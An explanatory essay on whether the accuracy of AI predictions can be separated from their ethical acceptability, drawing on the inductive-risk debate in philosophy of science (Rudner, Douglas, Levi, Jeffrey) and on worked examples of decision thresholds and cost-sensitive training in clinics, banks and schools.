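# Can predictive accuracy and ethical acceptability be separated in AI outputs?

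## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

An AI system can make inaccurate predictions. It can also produce outputs that nobody should produce, share or use. A common approach to both problems is to make the predictions accurate first and consider ethics afterwards. Whether this can work depends on how far people can separate judgments about what the evidence supports from judgments about what is good or harmful. Philosophers of science have debated this separation since the mid-twentieth century, first in the work of scientists and more recently in machine learning.

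In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that deep neural networks guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than humans did. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which cites their paper, describes a wider belief that AI models can infer a person's health, sexuality or politics from the mundane data that companies easily collect. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) summarises critics' case against inferring such traits from faces. Critics doubt the accuracy because the models may be picking up culturally variable habits of presentation rather than anything biological. They also object that such systems reinforce stereotypes and help people to discriminate. Better data might answer the doubt about accuracy, but it would not answer the objection about discrimination. It might even make the harm worse, because in a country that punishes homosexuality, a reliable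 guess is more dangerous to the person in the photograph than a random one.

Accuracy is how closely a system's predictions match what happens, as scored by a stated measure. Ethical acceptability is a matter of whether it is morally permissible to produce, state or use an output. To ask whether the two are separable is to ask at least three things:

- Can an output be accurate and unacceptable, or acceptable and inaccurate?
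- Can people define, pursue and measure accuracy without making value judgments?
- Can one party supply the predictions and another supply the values?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An exam mark can be correct by the marking scheme and still unfair to the candidate, so correctness and fairness can differ, but whoever wrote the scheme still had to decide what deserved marks. If accuracy does involve value judgments, a division of labour might still be possible, provided that the people who will use the predictions can state their values in advance.

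The easiest question to settle is whether outputs can be accurate but unacceptable, or inaccurate but acceptable. The photographs show how an accurate output could be unacceptable. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of inaccurate but acceptable outputs. It reports attempts to predict nearly 500 facts about American teenagers and their families from earlier survey answers, and most of the predictions were poor. Princeton's ethics board had approved the research, and the poor results are worth knowing because agencies already use predictive models in child protection and criminal justice. The same predictions would have been unacceptable if such an agency had relied on them to remove children from their homes.

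### Making, stating and acting on a prediction

That last contrast depends on which act is being judged morally. Someone may object to making a prediction, to stating it, or to acting on it. A correct statement about someone's sexuality can expose them even if the speaker does nothing more. An advertiser who targets people by predicted race acts on the prediction but doesn't have to state it to anyone.

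Whether making a prediction can be morally wrong in itself is more contentious. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) discuss researchers who want to measure gender gaps but lack records of gender, so they predict it from names or images. Dong and Wang ask separately whether such a prediction is valid, meaning that it measures a concept well, and whether it is legitimate, meaning that it deserves social authority. They argue that a gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender, and that every gender prediction does so to some degree. But they hold that the predicted labels can still give valid figures on discrimination against women. They would allow the labels to be used if this helps combat discrimination, no other reasonable method would bring the same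 benefit, and researchers keep the harm as small as possible.

So Dong and Wang think part of the wrong lies in assigning the label, before anyone uses it. Someone who thinks all the harm lies in use will reply that a guess hurts nobody if a computer averages it with others and then deletes it. Some cases favour this reply. In 2013, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used predictions of race to detect disparities in car lending. It was looking for a pattern across borrowers, so no single borrower's label mattered. The disagreement affects the division of labour, because a plan to hand over predictions and leave the values to others assumes that making the predictions is mostly innocent.

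### How a predictive model is made

Finding where value judgments enter requires listing the steps of the work in order. Cantrell and colleagues give real details for most of these steps.

Someone first chooses a target, the quantity the model will predict. Cantrell and colleagues started with the 1,616 variables in the main survey file for age 15, added 43 more measures, and excluded 1,175 that did not suit their method, leaving 484 targets. These include household income, how often the youth eats breakfast on school days, and whether a school has ever suspended or expelled the youth. They point out that their list reflects what the survey had collected. It includes the darkness of the youth's skin, which researchers would normally use to explain other outcomes rather than try to predict.

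The team's data came from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000 and deliberately over-represents births to unmarried mothers. The answers collected between birth and age nine yielded more than 15,000 features, the recorded items a model can use to make predictions. The team analyzed 2,121 families, half of the sample, and kept the other half for a later check.

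A loss function measures how bad each prediction error is, and training adjusts the model to minimise it. A common choice is squared error. If *y* is 1 when the outcome happens and 0 when it does not, and *p* is the predicted probability, the loss on one case is (*y* − *p*)². For a pupil whom the school suspends, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 and a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.16. For a pupil whom it does not suspend, the same predictions give losses of 0.81 and 0.36, so squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily. Cantrell and colleagues judged their finished models by a related measure, *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from predicting the training average for everybody. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average.

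The learning method is the procedure that turns data into a trained model. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, warns that writers use "algorithm" for both the procedure and the model, which makes it unclear which choices they are calling value-laden. A complaint about unequal error rates, for example, concerns the trained model. In the survey study, the researchers combined two ways of scaling the features, ten ways of selecting them and 17 kinds of model. With further tuning, this produced as many as 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best model for each outcome using some families and tested it on others, because a model chosen for doing well on a set of cases will look better on those cases than it is. Even the chosen models typically did little better than a very simple benchmark.

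The trained model gives each new case a score, often a probability. A research project can stop there, but an institution that wants to act on the score also needs an action and a decision threshold, the score at or above which it treats the prediction as a yes. A school district could use the same model for predicting suspensions to offer a counsellor to every pupil at or above the threshold, or to search those pupils' bags.

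Suppose a model estimates the probability that a school will suspend each of its 1,000 pupils. In this invented example, it gives 0.8 to 100 pupils, 0.4 to 200 and 0.1 to the remaining 700. The model is calibrated if, among cases given probability *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. Here that means the school later suspends 80 of the first group, 80 of the second and 70 of the third. The base rate, the share of the whole population for which the outcome is true, is then 23 per cent. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every pupil 0.23 would also be calibrated but would not distinguish between pupils.

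Once the district sets a threshold, it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a yes when the true answer is no, and a false negative is a no when the true answer is yes.

| Decision threshold | Flagged, later suspended | Flagged, never suspended (false positives) | Not flagged, later suspended (false negatives) | Not flagged, never suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 150 | 750 |
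| 0.3 | 160 | 140 | 70 | 630 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes neither the scores nor their calibration. At 0.3, the district correctly flags 80 more pupils who are heading for suspension and wrongly flags 120 more who are not. The higher threshold produces fewer total errors, 170 against 210, but that is a reason to prefer it only for someone who thinks the two kinds of error are equally bad. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, together with the harm that may follow.

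### The value-free ideal

The hope of keeping moral judgment out of the technical steps has an older counterpart in the philosophy of science, called the value-free ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes it as the view that scientists should strive to minimise the influence of contextual values on scientific reasoning, for example when they gather evidence and when they assess or accept theories. Contextual values are moral, personal, social, political and cultural values, such as justice or the conservation of nature. They are also called "non-epistemic" values, a term that includes practical considerations. Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's formulation, that the evaluation and acceptance of results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

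The value-free ideal allows scientists to have values and to act on them in some parts of their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four stages of research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading and applying the results. Almost everyone accepts that values affect the first and last stages. A researcher may study cancer, for example, because it kills people. The dispute is only about gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. A defender of the ideal can therefore accept that values guide the choice of what a model predicts and how people act on its predictions, so pointing to either is not an objection to the ideal.

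The steps in between, such as choosing a loss function, are harder to classify. That choice could be part of posing the problem, where values are welcome, or part of solving it. Sterkenburg first treats it as part of posing the problem, but later grants that the boundary is not so clear in the design of real systems.

Epistemic values, which the ideal permits everywhere, are considerations that bear on whether a claim is true or well supported. The usual examples are predictive accuracy, scope, simplicity, explanatory power and coherence with accepted theories. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* discusses Daniel Steel's proposal to define them as the values that promote acquiring true beliefs. This definition clearly separates epistemic values from others, but scientists may be unable to tell whether a value is epistemic until they know which beliefs are true. Some philosophers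 deny that the two kinds of value can be distinguished at all.

An ideal also differs from a claim that people can live up to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "value-neutrality thesis" is the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and assess theories without contextual value judgments. Someone can reject that thesis and still keep a version of the ideal. According to Elliott, Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga hold that scientists do well to minimise the influence of values even though they cannot eliminate it, much as people do well to try to be impartial.

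Brown (2024) reports in *Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)* that philosophers of science came close to a consensus in favour of the ideal for several decades after the mid-twentieth century. Brown finds a near consensus against it among specialists now, though defences keep appearing.

### Values as causes and values as reasons

Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four ways a value can relate to a choice: it can justify the choice, motivate it, cause it, or be affected by it. This distinction helps show what is wrong with one argument against the ideal, which is that predictive models have values in them because the people who build them have values.

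A person's values can help cause someone else's choice without being a reason for it. Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* gives the example of Keira, who wants to save money and lists the ten cheapest dogs at the animal shelter. Her son Randall then picks the cutest of the ten. Her frugality helped cause his choice, but it isn't part of his reason for it. An engineer may be in Randall's position. The school district pays for a model because it wants fewer suspensions, and the engineer then picks whichever method predicts best on held-out data. The district's concern helped cause the engineer's choice, but the engineer's reason for it is the method's predictive accuracy.

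Sterkenburg applies this to machine learning and concludes that value-ladenness in the causal sense is trivial. Someone always decides to take on a practical problem for reasons that are not purely epistemic, and that decision is a cause of every later choice. It is just as trivial that a model's errors affect things people care about once the model is in use. The short argument therefore succeeds, but it applies equally to a careful model, a rigged model and a thermometer. It leaves open whether anyone needed a value judgment to defend a particular step. Tracing the causes can still be worthwhile, for instance to find out whose interests shaped a data set.

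Reasons are more informative, and they also divide into two kinds, motivating and justifying. Sterkenburg borrows Ward's example of a politician who votes to expand healthcare for the elderly because he owns a nursing home. His motivating reason is profit. The justifying reason he offers is that the present system is unequal, which may be a good reason.

Design choices can have different kinds of reasons behind them, as Sterkenburg shows with an early neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They made the network look for the same local features all over the image because a feature that helps in one place is likely to help in another, which is an epistemic reason based on knowledge of shapes. They measured error by its square partly because their training procedure needed a loss function with well-behaved derivatives, which a plain count of mistakes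 lacks. This second reason is practical and not obviously moral, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether to class such reasons with ethical and social values.

When the evidence leaves several options equally good, an engineer could choose between them by tossing a coin. Ward thinks this shows that non-epistemic values need not motivate the choice. The choice would still affect things people value, since a randomly chosen model can do as much damage as any other. The engineer would no longer need to cite a value to justify the option chosen, but only because they would have stopped offering a justification for it. Ward holds that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as the claim that scientists need non-epistemic values to justify choices in which they might be wrong.

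## Why acting on an uncertain prediction needs a judgment about harm

The best-known form of the argument from inductive risk comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 article, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argued that scientists make moral judgments in their role as scientists ("qua" means "in the role of"), and not only as citizens or employees. He found the usual arguments for this conclusion weak because they pointed either to values that the value-free ideal already allows, such as those behind the choice of a research problem, or to personal preferences that good scientists try to keep out of their results.

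### Rudner's argument

Rudner's own argument has three premises:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.

If all three are true, scientists make a moral judgment whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis.

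Rudner illustrates the third premise with two cases from industrial quality control. In one, the hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. In the other, it is that a lot of machine-stamped belt buckles, from which a sample has been inspected, is free of defects. Suppose the tests make each hypothesis 99 per cent probable. It would be reasonable to ship the buckles but not the drug. The evidence is equally strong, so the difference must come from what happens if the hypothesis is false.

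Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. A stricter level makes false positives rarer, but with the same amount of data the test also misses more real effects. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the three commonly used levels it lists. He concludes that a scientist who picks a level is deciding how much risk of error to take, and that this decision should depend on the consequences of an error.

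Rudner claims that anyone who sets out in full why a scientist was right to accept a hypothesis will have to include a value judgment. He leaves it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether working scientists consciously weigh harms. He wonders, for example, how high a probability the physicists of the Manhattan Project demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in that form. He thinks that if scientists make such value judgments without noticing, an essential part of their method is "scientifically out of control".

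Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities, not accept hypotheses. Somebody still eventually has to act on those probabilities. A school district given a probability of 0.4, for example, must either search a pupil's bag or not search it.

### Working out the threshold from the costs

A predictive model makes it possible to state Rudner's third premise exactly. Let *p* be the probability that the true answer is yes. Let C1 be the cost of a false positive and C2 the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A yes is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost, the average over many such cases, is (1 − *p*) × C1. A no is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C2. Saying yes is at least as good as saying no when

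(1 − *p*) × C1 ≤ *p* × C2,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of C1 to C2, since doubling both leaves it unchanged. Correct decisions may also cause harm, as when a patient who really is ill has to go through treatment. C1 and C2 then stand for how much worse each error is than the correct decision would have been for the same person.

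Suppose three people have probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7 of having a disease, and a clinic must decide whom to call back for another test.

| Costs of the two errors | Threshold | Whom the clinic calls back |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 | The people at 0.3 and 0.7 |
| The errors cost the same | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 | The person at 0.7 |
| A false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss | 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 | Nobody |

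Whether a clinic should call back a patient with a predicted 0.3 probability of disease depends on how harmful each error would be. If we score the harm of a false alarm as 1 and of a miss as 9, calling her back has an expected harm of 0.7 and leaving her alone has an expected harm of 2.7, so the clinic should call her back. If both errors score 1, the same prediction gives expected harms of 0.7 and 0.3, and the clinic should leave her alone.

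Software often turns a probability into a yes at 0.5 unless the user changes the setting. Justifying this default takes a value judgment, even though keeping it can look like a way to avoid one. A threshold *t* minimises expected cost when C1/C2 equals *t*/(1 − *t*), and at 0.5 that ratio is 1. So anyone who defends 0.5 as a general rule has to defend the view that a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss, which few doctors would accept for a serious disease. An engineer who leaves the default alone may never have compared the two errors. In Ward's terms, the errors being equally bad is then not the engineer's motivating reason, but it is still what would have to be true to justify the choice.

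The judgment can often be rough. The clinic calls back the same one person at any threshold above 0.3 and no higher than 0.7, so it only needs to know that a miss is between about 0.43 and 2.33 times as bad as a false alarm.

The school district has to know what it will do with flagged pupils before it sets a threshold, because the harm from an error depends on that action. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 correctly flagged 80 more pupils and wrongly flagged 120 more, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false positive. If a flagged pupil gets an appointment with a counsellor, a false positive wastes an hour, and the district could reasonably accept 120 of them to reach 80 pupils who need help. If a flagged pupil has her bag searched, the district would be treating 120 more pupils as suspects without cause, and it is not obvious that searching the other 80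 would help anyone. There is therefore no correct threshold for predicting "will be suspended" without knowing what action will follow. The same reasoning applies to a system that must decide whether to answer a question.

A clinic might prefer to guard against the worst outcome, however unlikely it is, rather than minimise expected harm. That choice is also a judgment about harm, and it gives a different threshold.

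### Errors before the final decision

Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of research, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also risk error when they choose a method, record observations as data, and interpret the data. If they can foresee that an error at one of these points would hurt people, they need non-epistemic values there too.

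The main example in Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, that regulators relied on. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. An expert who is unsure about a slide still has to record something. Experts who tend to record doubtful slides as healthy will make dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation and more illness. If they tend to record those slides as cancerous, the result may be expensive regulation that protects nobody. Douglas reports that an industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

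The labels used to train machine learning models often come from people making judgments of this kind. A model trained on those slides would learn to label doubtful cases the way the experts did. A hospital could not undo that tendency later by choosing its decision threshold carefully, unless someone had recorded which slides were doubtful.

Other philosophers had accepted that somebody must weigh the consequences of error but denied that it should be the scientist. Ernan McMullin, for instance, assigned the task to the people who apply the science. Douglas replies that people treat scientists as authorities, so a scientist who declares a chemical safe can expect others to act on the statement. She adds that scientists take many of the risks early in their research, so the people who apply the results never hear about those risks and cannot weigh them.

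Both answers rest on the ordinary moral duty to think about what one's mistakes could do. The law punishes reckless driving because drivers have this duty. Institutions also adjust to the errors they most want to avoid. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas sees only two ways scientists could be exempt from the duty. Knowledge might be so valuable that it outweighs everything else, but societies restrict experiments on human beings and cancel costly research projects, so they evidently don't believe that. Somebody else might take over the duty, but that overseer would have to follow every choice in the laboratory, have the power to change it, and still depend on the researchers to notice what could go wrong. Before the first atomic test, several theoretical physicists realised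 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Hans Bethe, calculated that the chance was infinitesimally small. Few people outside Los Alamos could have recognised the danger or calculated its probability.

Douglas does not extend the duty to every scientific choice. She thinks considerations of harm play little or no part when hardly any uncertainty remains, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake.

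### Costs inside a trained classifier

Some models never output a probability, so their users cannot set a threshold afterwards. Karaca (2021) argues in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that the makers of binary classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, need social values while they are building them. In his main example, a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers, which sets a cut-off and the weights for facts such as income and savings. The model multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results, and approves the loan application if the total exceeds the cut-off.

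If every mistake adds the same amount to the loss, training maximises the share of correct answers. Engineers call this cost-insensitive training. In cost-sensitive training, they first assign each kind of mistake its own penalty in a table called the cost matrix. A bank that is eager for business will count it as worse to turn away a customer who would have repaid than to lend to one who won't, and a cautious bank will do the opposite. The two banks would therefore get different models from the same records. Engineers can't work out from the records how heavily to weigh one mistake against the other.

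Karaca's medical example shows that counting mistakes can be a poor way to judge a model. A missed cancer may delay life-saving treatment, whereas a false alarm leads to some extra checks. Cancer is also rare among the people tested. If one patient in 100 has it, a model that classifies everyone as cancer-free is right 99 per cent of the time but finds no cases.

Engineers can build costs into models that output scores as well, and then the scores change their meaning. Suppose they train a model with squared error but make errors on people who have the disease count nine times as much. For a person whose true probability is *p*, the score *s* that minimises the expected loss, 9*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*², is

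*s* = 9*p* / (9*p* + 1 − *p*).

The clinic's three patients would get scores of about 0.32, 0.79 and 0.95 instead of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic would call back the two patients with the higher scores, as it would with the original probabilities and a threshold of 0.1. But a doctor who read 0.79 as the chance of disease would be badly wrong, because that patient's original probability was 0.3.

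Karaca holds that engineers should set the costs according to how much risk the model's intended users can tolerate. This is too narrow when other people also stand to lose. In the credit example, the user is the bank, which loses a little profit when it refuses a good customer, while the customer may lose the chance to buy a house. The threshold formula works with any costs, so deciding whose losses to include is a further moral question.

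Karaca also thinks that values play a smaller role than Douglas supposes. Once engineers have chosen a measure and a set of test cases, they check the model's fit by comparing its answers with the true ones, and he regards this comparison as purely epistemic. Values matter again when someone has to decide whether the fit is good enough for the intended use.

The same task can require very different levels of accuracy depending on how the result is used. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* imagines a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If an office building uses it to switch on the lights, 75 per cent accuracy would be annoying but acceptable. If a self-driving car uses it to avoid pedestrians, the makers should demand near perfection. Johnson makes the same point by adapting Rudner's belt buckle example to compare buckles for trousers with buckles for car seats.

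Her example concerns how reliable a detector must be before anyone installs it. A car maker must also decide how confident the detector must be each time before the car brakes. Overall accuracy helps little with that decision because it counts failing to detect a pedestrian and braking hard for a shadow equally. Failing to detect a pedestrian is usually far worse, which favours a low confidence threshold, but a car that often brakes for shadows will eventually cause a rear-end collision.

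### Levi's objection: believing is not acting

The clinic, the bank and the car all have to act. Rudner's conclusion was about accepting hypotheses, and the philosopher Isaac Levi objected in the early 1960s that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) explains his point by identifying a premise that Rudner needs but leaves unstated, which is that accepting a hypothesis as true amounts to choosing to act on it for the sake of some particular goal. Without that premise, the harm a mistake would do is a reason for or against an action, but has no bearing on what to believe. For Levi, someone who is deciding what to believe should weigh possible errors only in light of epistemic aims.

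People often act on a claim without believing it. A doctor may call back the patient at 0.3 while believing she is probably healthy. Uygun Tunç and Tunç point out that engineers rely on Newton's mechanics even though they know it is, strictly speaking, false. Governments sometimes act on weak evidence because waiting would be dangerous, but scientists do not start believing a hypothesis just because a government has acted on it.

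One could resist Levi by denying that belief and action are separate. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, notes that American pragmatists such as Charles Sanders Peirce thought of beliefs as rules for action. The doctor seems to be a counterexample, since she believes the patient is well but acts as if the patient might be ill. A pragmatist could answer that she really believes the patient has a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and acts on that belief. But then her belief is a probability, and the moral judgment is about how to act on it, which is roughly Levi's position.

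Douglas has a better reply, because it does not depend on any theory of belief. Scientists make public statements, and making a statement is an action. Elliott reads Douglas as arguing about which claims scientists may responsibly offer as a basis for action, and as agreeing that values should not dictate what anyone believes to be true. If Elliott is right, Douglas and Levi disagree less than they first seem to.

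Uygun Tunç and Tunç are not satisfied with this reply either. They accept that publishing a result is an action but argue that it is an act of speech with its own duties. In their view, authors should be honest, disclose and justify their methods, and claim no more than their research supports. If authors do that and hedge their conclusions as scientists usually do, whoever decides to act on those conclusions is responsible for any harm. Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021) also holds that Douglas and her ally Torsten Wilholt have not refuted Levi.

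This defence is convincing for a cautious journal article read by other experts, but much less so for a bare label, such as "tumour" or "high risk", on a busy official's screen. The label has no hedges, and the system's designers know that officials will act on it. So Levi's distinction may well hold for a scientist's private probability estimate, but it does not help someone who has to justify searching a bag or refusing a loan.

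### Whether social values make thresholds less arbitrary

Douglas and others say that evidence alone never determines how much evidence is enough, so any threshold would be arbitrary without social values. Uygun Tunç and Tunç's second objection is that social values don't remove the arbitrariness.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç imagine researchers testing whether a drug increases women's risk of breast cancer. For feminist reasons, the researchers think overlooking a real danger is worse than reporting a false one, so they relax the significance level from 0.05 to 0.09. Feminist values may support relaxing the level, but they can't justify treating a p-value of 0.0899 as showing a danger and a p-value of 0.0901 as not showing one. Uygun Tunç and Tunç compare the problem to the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. "Enough evidence" is vague, like "tall" and "old", and people can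 use vague expressions sensibly without drawing a sharp line.

They also deny that epistemic thresholds are arbitrary in any worse sense. Particle physicists use a much stricter significance level than psychologists, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute this to differences in typical sample sizes and in the share of tested hypotheses that are likely to be true. Within the social sciences, hypotheses that would please liberals face the same 5 per cent level as those that would please conservatives. A common level lets researchers compare and combine their studies, which would be harder if each team chose its own level according to its values. The later version of their paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), bases the case on reliabilism, the view that a conclusion is justified if the procedure behind it is reliable, even though the procedure may fail in a single case.

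Social values can't supply a precise threshold, but this matters little for decisions about action. At the threshold, acting and not acting have the same expected harm, so a small mistake in placing it adds little harm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold is 0.1, and wrongly leaving out a patient with a predicted risk of 0.101 adds only 0.01 units of expected harm. The ratio of harms therefore needs to be only roughly right, but it must be accurate enough to distinguish a threshold of 0.1 from one of 0.9.

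Their point about true and false hypotheses also fits a more general version of the formula. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Nonepistemic Values*, recommend signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell signals from noise, as a guide to how far scientists should adjust their thresholds. Let *b* be the base rate. According to that theory, a piece of evidence justifies a yes if it is more probable when the answer is yes than when it is no, by a factor of at least

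((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (C1/C2).

If one hypothesis in 100 is true and both errors are equally bad, the evidence must be at least 99 times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false to justify acting on it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a factor of 11 is enough. As Uygun Tunç and Tunç say, base rates can therefore explain why two fields with the same values demand different amounts of evidence. But whatever the base rate, the evidence required also depends on how bad one error is compared with the other.

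To keep social values out, they have to treat both C1 and C2 as epistemic losses, where C1 is the loss to science from a false claim and C2 is the loss from a missed discovery. They do describe the choice of a significance level as a trade-off between accuracy and discovery. This epistemic reading is plausible for researchers deciding which results to build on in their next experiment. It doesn't work in the clinic, because a missed cancer is bad due to the harm to the patient, not a loss to science.

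### Values as standards and values as evidence

If values may influence what scientists accept, scientists could seemingly accept whatever suits them. Douglas tries to prevent this by limiting the role of values. They may help determine how much evidence a claim needs, which she calls an indirect role. They may not replace evidence, because wanting a claim to be true doesn't make it true. Values in a direct role act as "reasons in themselves to accept a claim" (Douglas 2009, quoted in Elliott).

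Suppose a company is testing whether its new drug is safe. Its scientists might demand very strong evidence because patients will die if they are wrong, or accept weaker evidence because patients are suffering while they wait. Both reasons concern the harm an error would do, and Douglas allows them. But Douglas does not allow the scientists to treat the company's need for money, or how much a safe drug would help patients, as a reason to think the drug is probably safe. In the formula, values may affect C1 and C2 but must not affect *p*.

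Using harm only to set the probability threshold for acting, and not as evidence, rules out wishful thinking. As long as both errors do some harm, the threshold lies between 0 and 1, so strong enough evidence will move the probability above or below it, whatever anyone prefers. A company that treated its hopes as evidence could go on believing in its drug whatever the trials found.

Douglas allows values a direct role in decisions that aren't about what is true. For example, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong even if the results would be perfectly accurate, so a moral value alone can rule out the experiment.

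Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that the rule gives much protection, because someone who may set the standard of evidence can set it so low that almost any claim passes, or so high that none does. They cite a 2011 demonstration that lax statistical standards could produce "evidence" that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. So there must be some limit on how far values can move the threshold. But they argue that a purely epistemic limit would bring back the value-free ideal, while without any limit the indirect role would have the same effect as the direct role that Douglas forbids.

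Under the formula, the relative harm of the two errors can settle a decision almost by itself. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.001 and the clinic calls back all three patients. This can be a sensible way to decide how to act. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false, and they don't have to believe there is a fire. It would be absurd to form beliefs this way, so the objection is strong against using social values to decide what is true, but weak when the question is what to do.

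The dilemma also leaves room for a middle position. An epistemic limit could set a minimum standard, and the potential harm could determine how much more to demand. Hoyningen-Huene makes a related argument in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*. He argues that value judgments about inductive risk do not threaten the objectivity of science, because they do not lower the thresholds that science sets for objectivity.

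Elliott worries instead that Douglas has not clearly distinguished the two roles. Douglas sometimes says that direct values concern the direct consequences of a choice, while indirect values concern the consequences of error. But suppose scientists wrongly declare a pesticide safe, regulators permit it, and more people get cancer. The cancers are both a fairly direct consequence of the scientists' statement and a consequence of error. At other times she contrasts intended consequences with those of error, which leaves out cases in which scientists accept a true hypothesis and something unintended happens. Elliott thinks she could repair the definition, for example by saying that values play an indirect role when they concern the possible consequences of error and a direct role otherwise.

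Even a better definition would not explain why scientists should consider the harm they would do by being wrong but not the good and harm they would do by being right. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might want scientists to weigh all the harms and benefits before accepting any claim, and would then have no use for the distinction. Elliott finds that Douglas relies on the view that scientists have a duty not to cause harm through recklessness or negligence but little or no duty to bring about good results, and this view needs its own defence.

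Even a clear, well-defended rule may be hard to enforce. Elliott describes a scientist who cares about women's welfare and accepts a theory that would promote it. She may have treated the benefit to women as evidence, asked for less evidence because of it, or judged the existing evidence more favourably. She may not know which, and her colleagues are in no better position to find out. She also has a motive to choose the most respectable explanation.

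Elliott grants that the task may be easier when scientists follow an explicit statistical rule, and predictive models often have one. An auditor who finds a threshold of 0.1 in a clinic's software can work out that someone treated a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and can ask who decided that and why. If the engineers build the same judgment into the training instead, the auditor will find an ordinary-looking threshold of 0.5. When a patient has a score of 0.79, the auditor will need the training records to discover that her chance of being ill is 0.3.

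## Whether reporting probabilities leaves the values to the user

The clinic, the bank and the school district each had to weigh one kind of error against another before acting on a prediction. If scientists and engineers supplied only probabilities, these users could do all the weighing, and the people producing the numbers might need no moral views. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this division of labour in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner.

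### One vaccine, two users

Jeffrey imagines a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. On Rudner's view, the scientist must decide whether this result makes it probable enough that the whole batch is safe to accept that hypothesis. But the hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. A physician may want it for children, and a veterinarian for pet monkeys. Suppose the probability is 0.99 and that, given the harm a mistake would do, the physician needs at least 0.999 and the veterinarian at least 0.95. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the physician, and rejecting it would mislead the veterinarian. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone who needs less. The scientist can serve both by reporting 0.99 and letting each compare it with their own threshold.

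People rely on a general scientific law in so many different decisions that the harm from wrongly accepting it varies from one to the next. This problem is hard to see in Rudner's quality-control examples because the use of a belt buckle is known. Jeffrey agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but he concludes that accepting hypotheses cannot be the scientist's job, since no one value judgment could suit every use of a hypothesis.

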